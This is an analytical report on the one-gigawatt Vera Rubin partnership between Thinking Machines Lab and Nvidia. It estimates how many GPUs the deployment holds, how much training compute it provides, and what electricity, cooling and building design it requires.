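# Thinking Machines Lab's one-gigawatt Vera Rubin commitment: chips, power, cost and financing

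## What Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia announced

On March 10, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, and Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, announced a partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's newest generation of AI computers, with a target of early 2027. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly what 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia also invested in the lab. The companies did not publish a price or the number of chips, so any estimate of the plan's hardware, buildings or cost has to start from the one-gigawatt figure.

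Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, founded the lab in February 2025 and runs it. It had about 120 employees at the time of the announcement, up from roughly 30 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Its first commercial product was Tinker, a cloud service that lets developers fine-tune existing AI models, or train them further for their own purposes. Tinker launched in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). In July 2026 the lab released Inkling, the first model it trained from scratch. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its weights are open, so anyone can download those numbers and modify the model. The lab acknowledged in its launch post,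 *Inkling* (2026), that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today". The second generation began with Inkling 2 Small on November 5, 2026. The lab kept that model's weights closed at first and planned to release them the following week, after outside safety testing, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The release would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, by the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The newest model, Inkling 2 Mini, is small enough to run on a laptop, according to Constantin's *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026).

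### The wording

Thinking Machines Lab (2026) posted the announcement on its news page, and Nvidia posted it on its blog in almost the same words. It contains four sentences besides the quotations from Murati and from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a closing paragraph on shared aims.

In the opening sentence, the companies describe a "multi-year strategic partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt" of Vera Rubin systems. They present this minimum as the partnership's purpose and do not say anywhere that the lab has ordered that much or promised to take it. Murati used looser wording on social media, where she wrote, "Together, we're working to deploy at least 1GW." ANI's *Thinking Machines Lab and NVIDIA announce partnership to deploy at least 1GW* (2026) reproduces her post. "Multi-year" means only that the arrangement lasts more than one year, so the gigawatt could arrive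 over two years or six.

Deployment is "targeted for early next year", but the companies did not specify whether they meant the first racks or the whole gigawatt. For Reuters, Hu (2026), in *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*, wrote that the lab would deploy the systems "starting early next year". Bloomberg Law described chips that the lab would deploy early next year and that would provide at least one gigawatt, which suggests the whole gigawatt would be deployed then. The Reuters reading seems better, because a partnership that delivered its whole minimum in the first months would have little need to be multi-year.

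The companies said the computers would train frontier models, meaning models near the leading edge of the field, and run "platforms delivering customizable AI at scale", which presumably include Tinker. They did not say how the computing power would be divided between the two uses, but Hu reported that it would mainly go to training.

The next commitment is a joint effort "to design training and serving systems for NVIDIA architectures". Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model for its users. The work involves fitting the lab's software closely to Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web describes it as optimizing the lab's products for that hardware. This can get more out of each chip, but it also makes a later switch to another supplier more expensive, since the lab would have to redo much of the tuning. Committing to Nvidia's hardware is a real choice for the lab, whose investors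 include the venture arm of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in these chips. The quoted sentence also includes a promise to broaden access to AI for businesses and researchers, but no detail that an outsider could measure.

Only the investment was already complete. Nvidia "has also made a significant investment" in the lab, but neither company gave an amount. They presented the money as support for the lab's long-term growth and did not tie it to hardware purchases. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the lab's law firm, reported that it had advised on "both the partnership and the investment", so the partnership was apparently a legal transaction of its own. The lab still may not be bound to take a gigawatt, because lawyers also draft framework agreements, under which the parties settle quantities and prices later.

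### What the companies left out

The announcement doesn't give a price, the number of chips or a site. The companies also did not disclose who will own the hardware, when the partnership ends, or what either owes the other if the deployment is late or falls short. The only public figure for the deal's value comes from the Financial Times, which put the chip supply at tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web.

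More details were published about other AI computing deals in 2026. In July, Nvidia and the Japanese consortium Noetra announced a 140-megawatt Vera Rubin project with 27,500 GPUs in 382 racks, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) gives locations in Texas and Missouri for Meta's agreements to get about 1.6 gigawatts of computing from Crusoe, a data center company. In a much smaller contract, the AI company Cohere is renting computing from the provider Boost Run for $525.6 million over five years, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* (2026).

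A private company has no general duty to publish such details, and the contract may well settle them. The two companies may also not have chosen a site or decided who would own the racks by March 2026. Nothing they published shows which is the case.

### Deploying, buying and renting

The companies used the word "deploy", which could equally describe a purchase or a rental. Hu wrote for Reuters that the lab would "procure" at least a gigawatt of processors, which most readers would take to mean a purchase. Bloomberg Law wrote that Nvidia "will supply chips".

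A lab that buys its computers must pay for them up front, or borrow the money, and find a building with enough power and cooling. The equipment loses value as newer chips appear, but the lab can resell it or use it as collateral for a loan. A lab that rents leaves most of this to a cloud company or a neocloud, a firm whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. The provider buys the same racks from Nvidia that the lab would have bought, houses them and charges for their use. The lab needs far less money up front and carries less of the risk that the hardware loses value quickly, but it pays the provider's margin and has no hardware when the contract ends.

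The lab's known arrangements are rentals. Google Cloud (2026) announced in April that it would provide the lab with more capacity, including GB300 NVL72 racks, which use Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin. The lab trained a smaller model on racks of that type, according to its post *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). In September the lab signed a contract worth $65 million a year for Crusoe to run its models. According to *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, the work runs on Nvidia's B200 chips, mostly in Crusoe's small, one-megawatt Spark data centers.

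Companies can also rent Vera Rubin systems. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle's cloud by July 2026. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported that Ineffable Intelligence, a young London lab led by the AlphaGo researcher David Silver, chose Google Cloud for its Vera Rubin computing. Meta's contracts with Crusoe suggest that renting can also work at the scale of a gigawatt.

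All this makes a rental at least as plausible as a purchase. But the lab's own record is fairly weak evidence, because a company may finance a gigawatt of capacity quite differently from a one-megawatt site, which is a thousand times smaller.

### Why the unit is watts

Ordering computers by the watt makes sense for a data center operator. A data center's grid connection has a fixed size and can take years to enlarge, so the operator needs to get as much useful computing as possible from the available power. Nvidia markets its products on this basis. In July 2026 it advertised that Vera Rubin NVL72 produces about ten times more tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) per megawatt than the preceding generation. Hsiao (2026) observed in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia is presenting electricity as the scarce resource, ahead of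 silicon. Nvidia also lists specifications for a 100-megawatt "AI factory" next to those for a single rack.

A figure in watts also lets engineers size the building, the cooling and the grid connection before anyone has chosen the exact mix of machines. But it measures only the power going in, so gigawatts from different years are a poor guide to how much computing two companies have. If Nvidia's tenfold claim held generally, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin would produce as much text as ten gigawatts of the older racks. The claim rests on a test with one model, and the ratio will differ for other work.

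There is a further ambiguity, and it affects every estimate that starts from the announcement. Engineers distinguish two quantities:

- **IT power** is the electricity that the computers, network equipment and storage draw.
- **Facility power** is the electricity that the whole site draws, including cooling and the losses from converting high-voltage current into the form that computers use.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power. If the computers, network and storage in a data center draw 100 megawatts, and cooling and conversion losses take another 20, facility power is 120 megawatts and the PUE is 1.2. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

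Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia did not say whether their gigawatt refers to facility power or IT power. At an illustrative PUE of 1.2, one gigawatt of facility power leaves about 833 megawatts for the computers. If the gigawatt is IT power, the computers get all 1,000 megawatts and the site needs 1,200. That would mean a fifth more hardware and presumably a fifth higher hardware cost. The phrase "one gigawatt of [...] systems" suggests IT power because it describes the machines rather than a site, but a press release's wording is weak evidence, and either reading could be correct.

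### Inside a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack

The main product in the Vera Rubin line is the NVL72, a rack the size of a tall cabinet that Nvidia sells as a single computer. It contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. A GPU, or accelerator, is a chip package built for the enormous number of simple calculations that AI requires. The CPUs are general-purpose processors that prepare data and direct the work. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, by the cloud vendor CUDO Compute, describes each Rubin package as containing two large pieces of silicon, called dies. Each rack therefore has 144 GPU dies, but Nvidia counts each package as one GPU.

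Nvidia publishes these figures for memory and connections:

| | One Rubin GPU | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 288 gigabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Speed of GPU memory | 19.2 terabytes per second | 1,400 terabytes per second |
| NVLink, connecting the GPUs within the rack | 3 terabytes per second | 216 terabytes per second |
| Network, connecting to other racks | 0.45 terabytes per second | 32.4 terabytes per second |
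| CPU memory | none | up to 54 terabytes |

CUDO Compute gives somewhat higher speeds, up to 22 terabytes per second for a GPU's memory and 3.6 for its NVLink connection. Nvidia's product page is the more authoritative source for these figures.

The lab's own Inkling model is an example of why computers are built this way. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its 975 billion parameters take up about 1.95 terabytes, which is nearly seven times the memory of one GPU but less than a tenth of the memory in the rack. Several GPUs must therefore share the model and continually exchange intermediate results as they calculate. By Nvidia's figures, a GPU can exchange data almost seven times faster with other GPUs in the rack than with the network outside. Within the rack, the 72 GPUs can therefore work as something close to a single machine.

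The NVL72 relies entirely on liquid cooling because so much hardware in one cabinet produces more heat than air can practically remove. The water can enter at up to 45°C. According to an Nvidia brochure, water that warm can shed its heat to the outside air through dry coolers, so less of the site's electricity goes to cooling and the PUE falls. The racks fit into data centers that already have liquid cooling, but an older, air-cooled hall would need new plumbing first.

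"Vera Rubin systems", however, is a broader term than NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes five types of rack in Nvidia's full design, of which only the NVL72 contains Rubin GPUs. The others hold CPUs, storage, network switches, or Groq-line chips that speed up text generation. Nvidia also offers a smaller server with eight Rubin GPUs. If the lab's gigawatt also has to power some of the supporting racks, less is left for the GPUs.

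## How many accelerators one gigawatt holds, and how much computing they provide

A gigawatt of facility power probably holds between 200,000 and 280,000 Rubin GPUs, and 230,000 is the best single estimate. These estimates are based on Nvidia's power rating for a Vera Rubin rack and on the Noetra project in Japan, whose chip count and power capacity are both public.

If 230,000 GPUs all worked on one model for 90 days, they would perform roughly 9 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, nearly twenty times as many as the largest training run publicly known in mid-2026. This total is less certain than the chip count because it depends heavily on the number format the lab trains in and on how much of the time the chips do useful work.

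### The formula

The number of GPUs a site can power is:

GPUs = 72 × facility power / (PUE × (1 + s) × rack power)

Dividing the facility power by the PUE gives the IT power. Some of that goes to equipment outside the GPU racks, such as network switches, storage and CPU-only racks. The ratio of this other equipment's power to the GPU racks' power is s, so an s of 0.15 means 15 kilowatts of other equipment for every 100 kilowatts of GPU racks. Dividing the IT power by 1 + s gives the power for the GPU racks. Dividing that by the power of one rack gives the number of racks, and each rack has 72 GPUs.

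If the gigawatt in the announcement means IT power, the PUE drops out of the formula.

### How much power a rack uses

The figures that circulated in 2026 were about 190 kilowatts for a rack at a lower setting and 230 at full power. The cloud vendor Spheron pointed out that both came from one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, so repetition did not make them better supported. Nvidia's documentation, *NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS Overview*, is now a better source and uses 227 kilowatts per rack.

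This is the rack's thermal design power at MaxP, the highest power setting for the GPUs. Engineers size cables and cooling for the thermal design power, but Nvidia warns that it doesn't predict how much power a rack will draw in use. Nvidia's MaxQ setting caps each GPU's power at the level where it does the most work per watt. A MaxQ rack uses 187 kilowatts, according to Manish AI, a personal engineering blog. The blog is a weaker source than Nvidia, but its figure is close to Kuo's.

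Server makers plan for similar loads. Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, and Gigabyte lists up to 240 for its version.

These racks need far more power than the previous generation's GB300 NVL72, which Manish AI puts at about 142 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes a late rise in each Rubin GPU's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which explains part of the difference. At the higher rating, the 72 GPUs use about 166 of the rack's 227 kilowatts, and the CPUs, switches, network cards and conversion losses take the rest. Any estimate that uses the older rating will overstate how many GPUs a gigawatt can power.

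### Three estimates

The table applies these figures to one gigawatt of facility power. The Noetra row starts from an announced project, and the others are calculated from rack power.

| Estimate | Basis | GPUs | Racks | Facility power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, scaled up | Announced GPUs, racks and megawatts | 196,000 | 2,730 | 5.09 kW |
| Middle case, MaxP | Nvidia's 227 kW; assumed PUE of 1.2 and s of 0.15 | 230,000 | 3,190 | 4.35 kW |
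| Middle case, MaxQ | Reported 187 kW; same assumptions | 279,000 | 3,880 | 3.58 kW |
| Ceiling, MaxP | 227 kW; all power reaches the racks | 317,000 | 4,410 | 3.15 kW |
| Ceiling, MaxQ | Reported 187 kW; all power reaches the racks | 385,000 | 5,350 | 2.60 kW |

The Noetra row scales up the 27,500 GPUs and 140 megawatts that James reported. The 140 megawatts are probably facility power, because *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) describes a "roughly 140 megawatt data center". Scaling up from Noetra is useful because the project's engineers had to allow for everything a working site needs. But 140 is a round number for a site that does not exist yet, and it may include room for growth. A larger site might also need less overhead per GPU.

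The middle case assumes two overheads that together require 1.38 kilowatts at the site's grid connection for every kilowatt of GPU racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a building plan, fits 1,152 GPUs, or 16 racks, into a "5MW power envelope". Sixteen racks at 227 kilowatts draw 3.63 megawatts, so Supermicro's overhead is also a factor of 1.38, although such close agreement is partly luck. Two hundred of these blocks make a gigawatt and contain 230,400 GPUs. Supermicro's envelope might cover only IT power, in which case a complete one-gigawatt site would hold fewer GPUs.

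Cooling affects the number of GPUs less than the choice between MaxP and MaxQ racks does, which changes it by about 49,000. Nvidia gives a PUE of 1.1 for Vera Rubin and 1.25 for Blackwell in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*. With MaxP racks and the same s, a PUE of 1.1 would allow 251,000 GPUs and 1.25 would allow 221,000.

The number of GPUs also depends on what the gigawatt measures. If it is IT power, the middle case rises to 276,000 GPUs at MaxP and 335,000 at MaxQ. The MaxQ figure is well above the range at the start of this section. It assumes both that the gigawatt is IT power and that the GPUs run at MaxQ, and there is little evidence for either.

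### Where the rest of the power goes

At MaxP, the ceiling is about 121,000 GPUs higher than the estimate from Noetra. The formula accounts for most of the gap:

- Cooling and conversion losses, at a PUE of 1.2, take the power of about 53,000 GPUs.
- Other IT equipment, at an s of 0.15, takes the power of another 34,000.
- The remaining 33,000 or so have no explanation in the published figures.

A large cluster needs the other IT equipment because thousands of racks can only work together through a network outside the racks, and the GPUs need storage to supply their data and save their progress. DataCenterNews describes a reference design from Nvidia and Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, in which clusters of GPU racks share central racks for networking, storage, CPUs and support. An s of 0.15 could be too low for a lab that trains AI agents, which may need more CPU racks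 than usual because CPUs run the software environments in which the agents practice.

Spare capacity probably explains much of the remainder. Operators hold back power for equipment failures, maintenance and later expansion, and they size cooling for the hottest days. Noetra's 382 racks would draw about 87 megawatts at their full rating, or 62% of the site's power. With the middle case's overheads, they would need about 120 megawatts, which leaves 20 unaccounted for. Noetra could be keeping that as a reserve, or its cooling and support equipment could need more than the middle case assumes.

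Nvidia's *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt with NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS* gives a similar breakdown for an example site of 100 megawatts. It assigns 20 megawatts to facility overhead, 10 to losses in the racks, 10 to failures, restarts and pauses for saving progress, and the remaining 60 to the AI work itself. Failures, restarts and pauses reduce the work the GPUs complete, not the number that fit on the site, so that deduction belongs in the calculation of computing further below.

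### Nvidia's figure of 400,000

Nvidia advertises a much higher density on its product page, listing 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. That would be 400,000 per gigawatt, which exceeds even the MaxQ ceiling of 385,000.

The figure is for a site that uses MaxLPS, Nvidia's power management system. An ordinary data center reserves enough electricity for every rack to draw its maximum at once, although that rarely happens. MaxLPS measures the actual draw, adjusts the limit on each GPU every few seconds, and moves unused power to the racks that need it. The operator can therefore install more racks than the site could run together at full power. Nvidia projects that the same site could hold up to 40% more GPUs this way.

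The formula roughly reproduces the 400,000 figure. At a PUE of 1.1, with 227-kilowatt racks and no other IT equipment, one megawatt supports 288 GPUs. Adding 40%, the largest projected gain from the software, gives 404, or 404,000 per gigawatt. Nvidia therefore seems to have assumed that gain, very efficient cooling and very little power for other equipment. To fit 400,000 GPUs in a gigawatt at that PUE, each rack would have to average about 164 kilowatts.

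Nvidia labels the 400 GPUs per megawatt an illustrative inference scenario and adds that testing of Vera Rubin "remains in progress". The supporting test also ran inference, using the DeepSeek-R1 model. MaxLPS cut the power reserved for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without reducing its output, which allowed 35% more racks. Both figures are far below 227 kilowatts, so the test evidently involved a light load. It shows that some racks leave a lot of power unused, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many racks a training site can hold.

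Training leaves less power to reassign because the GPUs in a large training run work in step and tend to reach their peak draw together. Nvidia acknowledges that a site used mostly for training may have to start with fewer racks and add more as its workload shifts toward inference. Thinking Machines Lab reportedly plans to use its capacity mainly for training, so 400,000 GPUs is better understood as a possible later total than as the number the lab could use from the start.

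### Huang's four to five million GPUs

Huang gave an even higher figure in September 2025, just after Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. He told CNBC that this was equivalent to between 4 million and 5 million GPUs, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pact*. That is 400,000 to 500,000 per gigawatt, around twice the middle case. The official announcement, NVIDIA (2025), mentioned only "millions of GPUs".

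Huang was probably counting dies. At two dies per package, his figure would mean 200,000 to 250,000 packages per gigawatt. The middle case and Supermicro's design are within that range, and Noetra is just below it.

The power figures support this reading. If Huang meant packages, each would have only 2 to 2.5 kilowatts of facility power, including cooling. But a package's share of a rack's power is 3.15 kilowatts at MaxP and 2.6 at MaxQ, before cooling. At the reported rating of 2.3 kilowatts, 500,000 packages alone would draw 1,150 megawatts, more than the whole gigawatt. Huang spoke before Nvidia reportedly raised that rating, but even at 1.8 kilowatts they would have drawn 900 megawatts. The lower figure of 400,000 packages would have been less implausible at the time, since they would have drawn 720 megawatts.

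Nvidia also counted dies in its product names at the time. It called its coming rack the Vera Rubin NVL144 and later renamed it the NVL72, according to an editor's note on its blog. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood lists the NVL144 at 3.6 exaflops for inference (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), and Nvidia gives the same speed for today's NVL72. The rack therefore contains as much silicon as before, but Nvidia now counts it as 72 GPUs instead of 144.

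This does not quite prove that Huang was counting dies rather than packages. He added that 4 to 5 million was also Nvidia's total shipments for 2025, twice the previous year's, as Li_Dan (2025) reported. But Blackwell packages also have two dies, so we can't tell from the comparison which he was counting. He may also have been averaging over several chip generations, because only the first of the ten gigawatts was due to use Vera Rubin. Even so, anyone who applies his figure to the lab's gigawatt should halve it to get the number of packages.

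### From chips to computing

The total computing in a training run is:

Operations = GPUs × peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. A computer can store each number in a model in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8 or 4. Using fewer bits saves memory and lets the chip process more numbers at once. For a Rubin GPU, Nvidia lists 4 petaflops (4 million billion operations per second) in the 16-bit format BF16, 17.5 in 8-bit formats, and 35 for training in its 4-bit format, NVFP4. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops for inference, but that speed assumes the chip can skip some calculations because many of the numbers are zero, so it would be misleading in an estimate of training.

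No chip runs at its peak for long. GPUs wait for data from memory and from one another, and a failure can force the whole run back to its last saved state. The table assumes that 230,000 GPUs average 30% of their peak over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 40%, every result would be a third higher. The last column compares each total with the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates were used to train xAI's Grok 4. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

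| Number format | Peak per GPU | Operations in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 petaflops | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 4 times |
| 8-bit | 17.5 petaflops | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 19 times |
| 4-bit | 35 petaflops | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 38 times |

The choice of number format changes the computing estimate almost ninefold, while varying the chip count from 200,000 to 280,000 changes it by a factor of only 1.4. The 8-bit row is a reasonable central case for a lab training in 2027. The 4-bit row is probably too high, because few training runs can do all their calculations at that precision and because chips spend more time waiting for data as arithmetic gets faster.

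MaxQ fits 21% more GPUs on the site, but each has less power and presumably runs more slowly, so total computing would rise by less than 21%. The total should still rise, since MaxQ is the setting with the best performance per watt.

### How this compares with other training runs

Training one model on the full gigawatt for three months would use about 9.4 × 10²⁷ operations, nineteen times as many as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace continued from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach that size around May 2027. The lab would therefore be roughly level with the trend if the full gigawatt was working by then and all of it went to such a run. If the lab could first do this a year later, it would be behind the trend by a factor of five.

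Some training runs since Grok 4 have very likely been larger, but the leading companies now disclose little about the size of their runs.

A lab would rarely use every chip for a single training run. Researchers need GPUs for smaller experiments and testing, and Thinking Machines Lab also has to serve its customers. A 90-day run in 8-bit formats using half of the gigawatt would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly nine times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

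In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, written for Epoch AI, Lee (2025) calculated how many GPT-4-sized training runs a data center could complete in a month using 16-bit arithmetic. The largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20, and Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach over 225 by the end of 2027. If training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate, the lab's gigawatt would complete about 35 runs a month at 30% of peak speed. That is more than the largest site of late 2025 could complete and about a sixth of Lee's projection for Fairwater. The comparison is rough because Lee may have assumed a different share of peak speed.

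The lab's own record makes the increase look much larger. Thinking Machines reported that it pretrained Inkling, meaning it gave the model its first and broadest training, on 45 trillion tokens. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token: 41 billion of the 975 billion. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Inkling this gives:

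6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A 90-day run on the full gigawatt, in 8-bit formats, would use about 850 times as much computing as Inkling's pretraining. The same hardware could do the arithmetic of that pretraining in about two and a half hours, or eleven hours in 16-bit formats. Actually training Inkling would take longer, because the work would not divide efficiently among 230,000 GPUs.

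The estimate for Inkling is also a minimum, because it leaves out everything after pretraining. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, notes that most of the later computing went into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The lab collected more than 30 million of these attempts. It has not published how much computing they used, but even if they doubled Inkling's total, the gigawatt run would still use over 400 times as much.

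### Ten and thirty times more output per megawatt

Nvidia's claims about output per megawatt suggest a still greater leap, but the largest of them concern inference.

| Claim for Vera Rubin NVL72 | Workload | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 times the tokens per megawatt (product page) | Kimi-K2-Thinking, with 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out | GB200 NVL72 |
| 10 times the tokens per watt (July 2026) | DeepSeek R1, at the cloud company CoreWeave | GB200 NVL72 |
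| Up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt (August 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on recorded coding sessions by AI agents | GB300 NVL72 |
| One-fourth the number of GPUs (projection) | Training a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens in a month | GB200 NVL72 |

The July result came from early production runs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026). CoreWeave also found that better software raised the output of the older GB200 racks more than fourfold in three months. A comparison of two generations can therefore change a lot with the older machine's software, and buyers should ask which version the baseline used.

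The August figure is three times as high even though its baseline, the GB300, is the newer Blackwell system. The main reason is probably the workload. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, explains that an agent's context, the text it has to keep in view, grows with every step and can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Nvidia ran the test itself, using recorded sessions from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had not yet reviewed the results. The figure of 30 is the best result across a range of operating conditions.

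Inference can produce such large ratios because a language model generates one token at a time, and for each one the GPUs have to read the model's active parameters and the stored context from memory. The calculations are fairly light, so the speed depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. As the context grows, or as users expect faster replies, an older system can handle fewer requests at once and its output per megawatt falls steeply. The newer system's output falls this way only at longer contexts or faster reply speeds. Comparing the two where only the older system's output has dropped gives a ratio far larger than the ratio of their arithmetic speeds.

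In pretraining, the text already exists, so the GPUs can process many tokens in parallel and use each parameter many times after reading it from memory. The speed of training therefore depends mostly on how fast the GPUs do arithmetic, and techniques for storing a long conversation or answering users quickly do not help. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

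Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating them is inference. A lab that does a lot of reinforcement learning, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling, would get some of the benefit. How much depends on how closely its tasks resemble Nvidia's tests.

According to the last claim in the table, pretraining a model takes a quarter as many Vera Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs, so each does four times as much work. But each also uses more electricity. A Vera Rubin rack draws 227 kilowatts at MaxP, against a reported 142 for a GB300 rack. If a GB200 rack draws about the same as a GB300, the fourfold gain per GPU shrinks to about 2.5-fold per megawatt. Vera Rubin's lower PUE, on Nvidia's figures, would raise that to about 2.8-fold. By this estimate, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems would pretrain a model about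 as fast as 2.8 gigawatts of Blackwell.

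## What data centers and electricity the deployment needs

A gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems would use about 7 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year. That is around three-quarters of what the city of Seattle uses, based on the figure in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $420 million a year, which is small next to hardware worth tens of billions of dollars. Getting the power is harder than paying for it, because a new US data center waits four years on average for a grid connection. Many developers build their own gas plants to avoid the wait.

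News and web searches on December 6, 2026 found no named site, landlord or power contract for the deployment, so the best evidence on what it needs comes from Nvidia's data center designs and sites of similar size that other companies have built.

### From the power line to the rack

Nvidia publishes a reference design, a template that developers can adapt, for the buildings that house its racks. In Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, last revised in August 2026, electricity reaches the GPUs in four steps:

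1. A transmission line brings power to the site at more than 100,000 volts. A high voltage needs less current for the same power, so the wires lose less energy as heat.
2. Transformers in the site's substation lower this to 34,500 volts. On-site generators and large batteries, if the site has them, connect at this level.
3. Smaller transformers at the building lower it again, to 480 volts.
4. Cables carry 480-volt alternating current to each rack, where units called power shelves convert it to low-voltage direct current.

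The last conversion happens inside the rack because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A rack drawing 227 kilowatts takes about 4,200 amps at 54 volts, the level its internal wiring uses, but would take only about 280 amps at 800 volts. *800 VDC Architecture*, a white paper by Huntington and Tu for Nvidia, describes an option to supply racks with 800-volt direct current, which later, denser generations will need. Vera Rubin's baseline is still the ordinary 480-volt supply, so the lab doesn't have to wait for a new kind of electrical equipment.

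Data centers commonly have batteries that keep the computers running until backup generators start. Nvidia's design provides such batteries for the core network and some of the cooling equipment, but not for the GPUs. A power cut would therefore stop a training run, which would have to restart from its last saved state. Nvidia doesn't explain the choice, but presumably batteries for hundreds of megawatts of GPUs would cost more than the lost work. A lab with paying customers might still want better protection for the racks that serve them.

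Diesel generators are not a practical main power source for a data center of this size in the United States. Federal air-pollution rules impose major permitting requirements on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI notes that generators supplying a gigawatt could reach that limit within a few hours.

The site's power draw can also swing quickly because the GPUs in a training run work in sync, while power plants work best with steady demand. Nvidia addresses this by storing a little energy close to the chips. In the first 800-volt equipment that Huntington and Tu describe, each 18.3-kilowatt power supply stores 1,200 joules, enough for about 66 milliseconds at full output. Batteries at the substation can smooth longer swings.

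### Carrying the heat away

Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, so a coolant of three parts water to one part propylene glycol flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, entering at up to 45°C and leaving at about 55°C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. A heat exchanger transfers the heat to a separate loop of water, which pumps send outside to dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. The cooled water then returns to the building.

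The reference design requires at least 1.5 liters of coolant a minute for each kilowatt, or about 340 liters a minute for a rack at 227 kilowatts. At that rate the coolant warms by roughly 10°C, which matches the temperatures above. The 3,190 racks in the middle case would together recirculate over a million liters a minute.

Water at 55°C can lose heat to the air even on a very hot day, so the site rarely needs refrigeration machines, called chillers. How often it needs them depends on the climate. Nvidia contrasts the Scottish Highlands with Phoenix and expects warmer sites to run chillers on a few days a year. Its reference design includes chillers, as well as air cooling for equipment outside the GPU racks.

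Dry coolers evaporate no water. Conventional cooling towers use roughly 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, according to Nvidia, which would be 2.6 billion gallons a year for a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts direct water use by all US data centers at about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023, so the choice of cooling system matters a great deal to a town with limited water. Using these racks does not guarantee low water use, since Supermicro's building plan for them includes cooling towers.

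### What the racks require of a building

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Older, air-cooled hall |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 227 kW at the highest setting | About 10 kW |
| Cooling | Liquid at up to 45°C | Chilled air |
| Electrical supply | 480 volts AC, or 800 volts DC | Cables and switchgear for much smaller loads |
| Floor load | Probably at least 2 metric tons per square meter | Often a raised floor with a lower limit |

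Schneider Electric's design for these racks uses the same 480-volt supply and 45°C coolant, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026).

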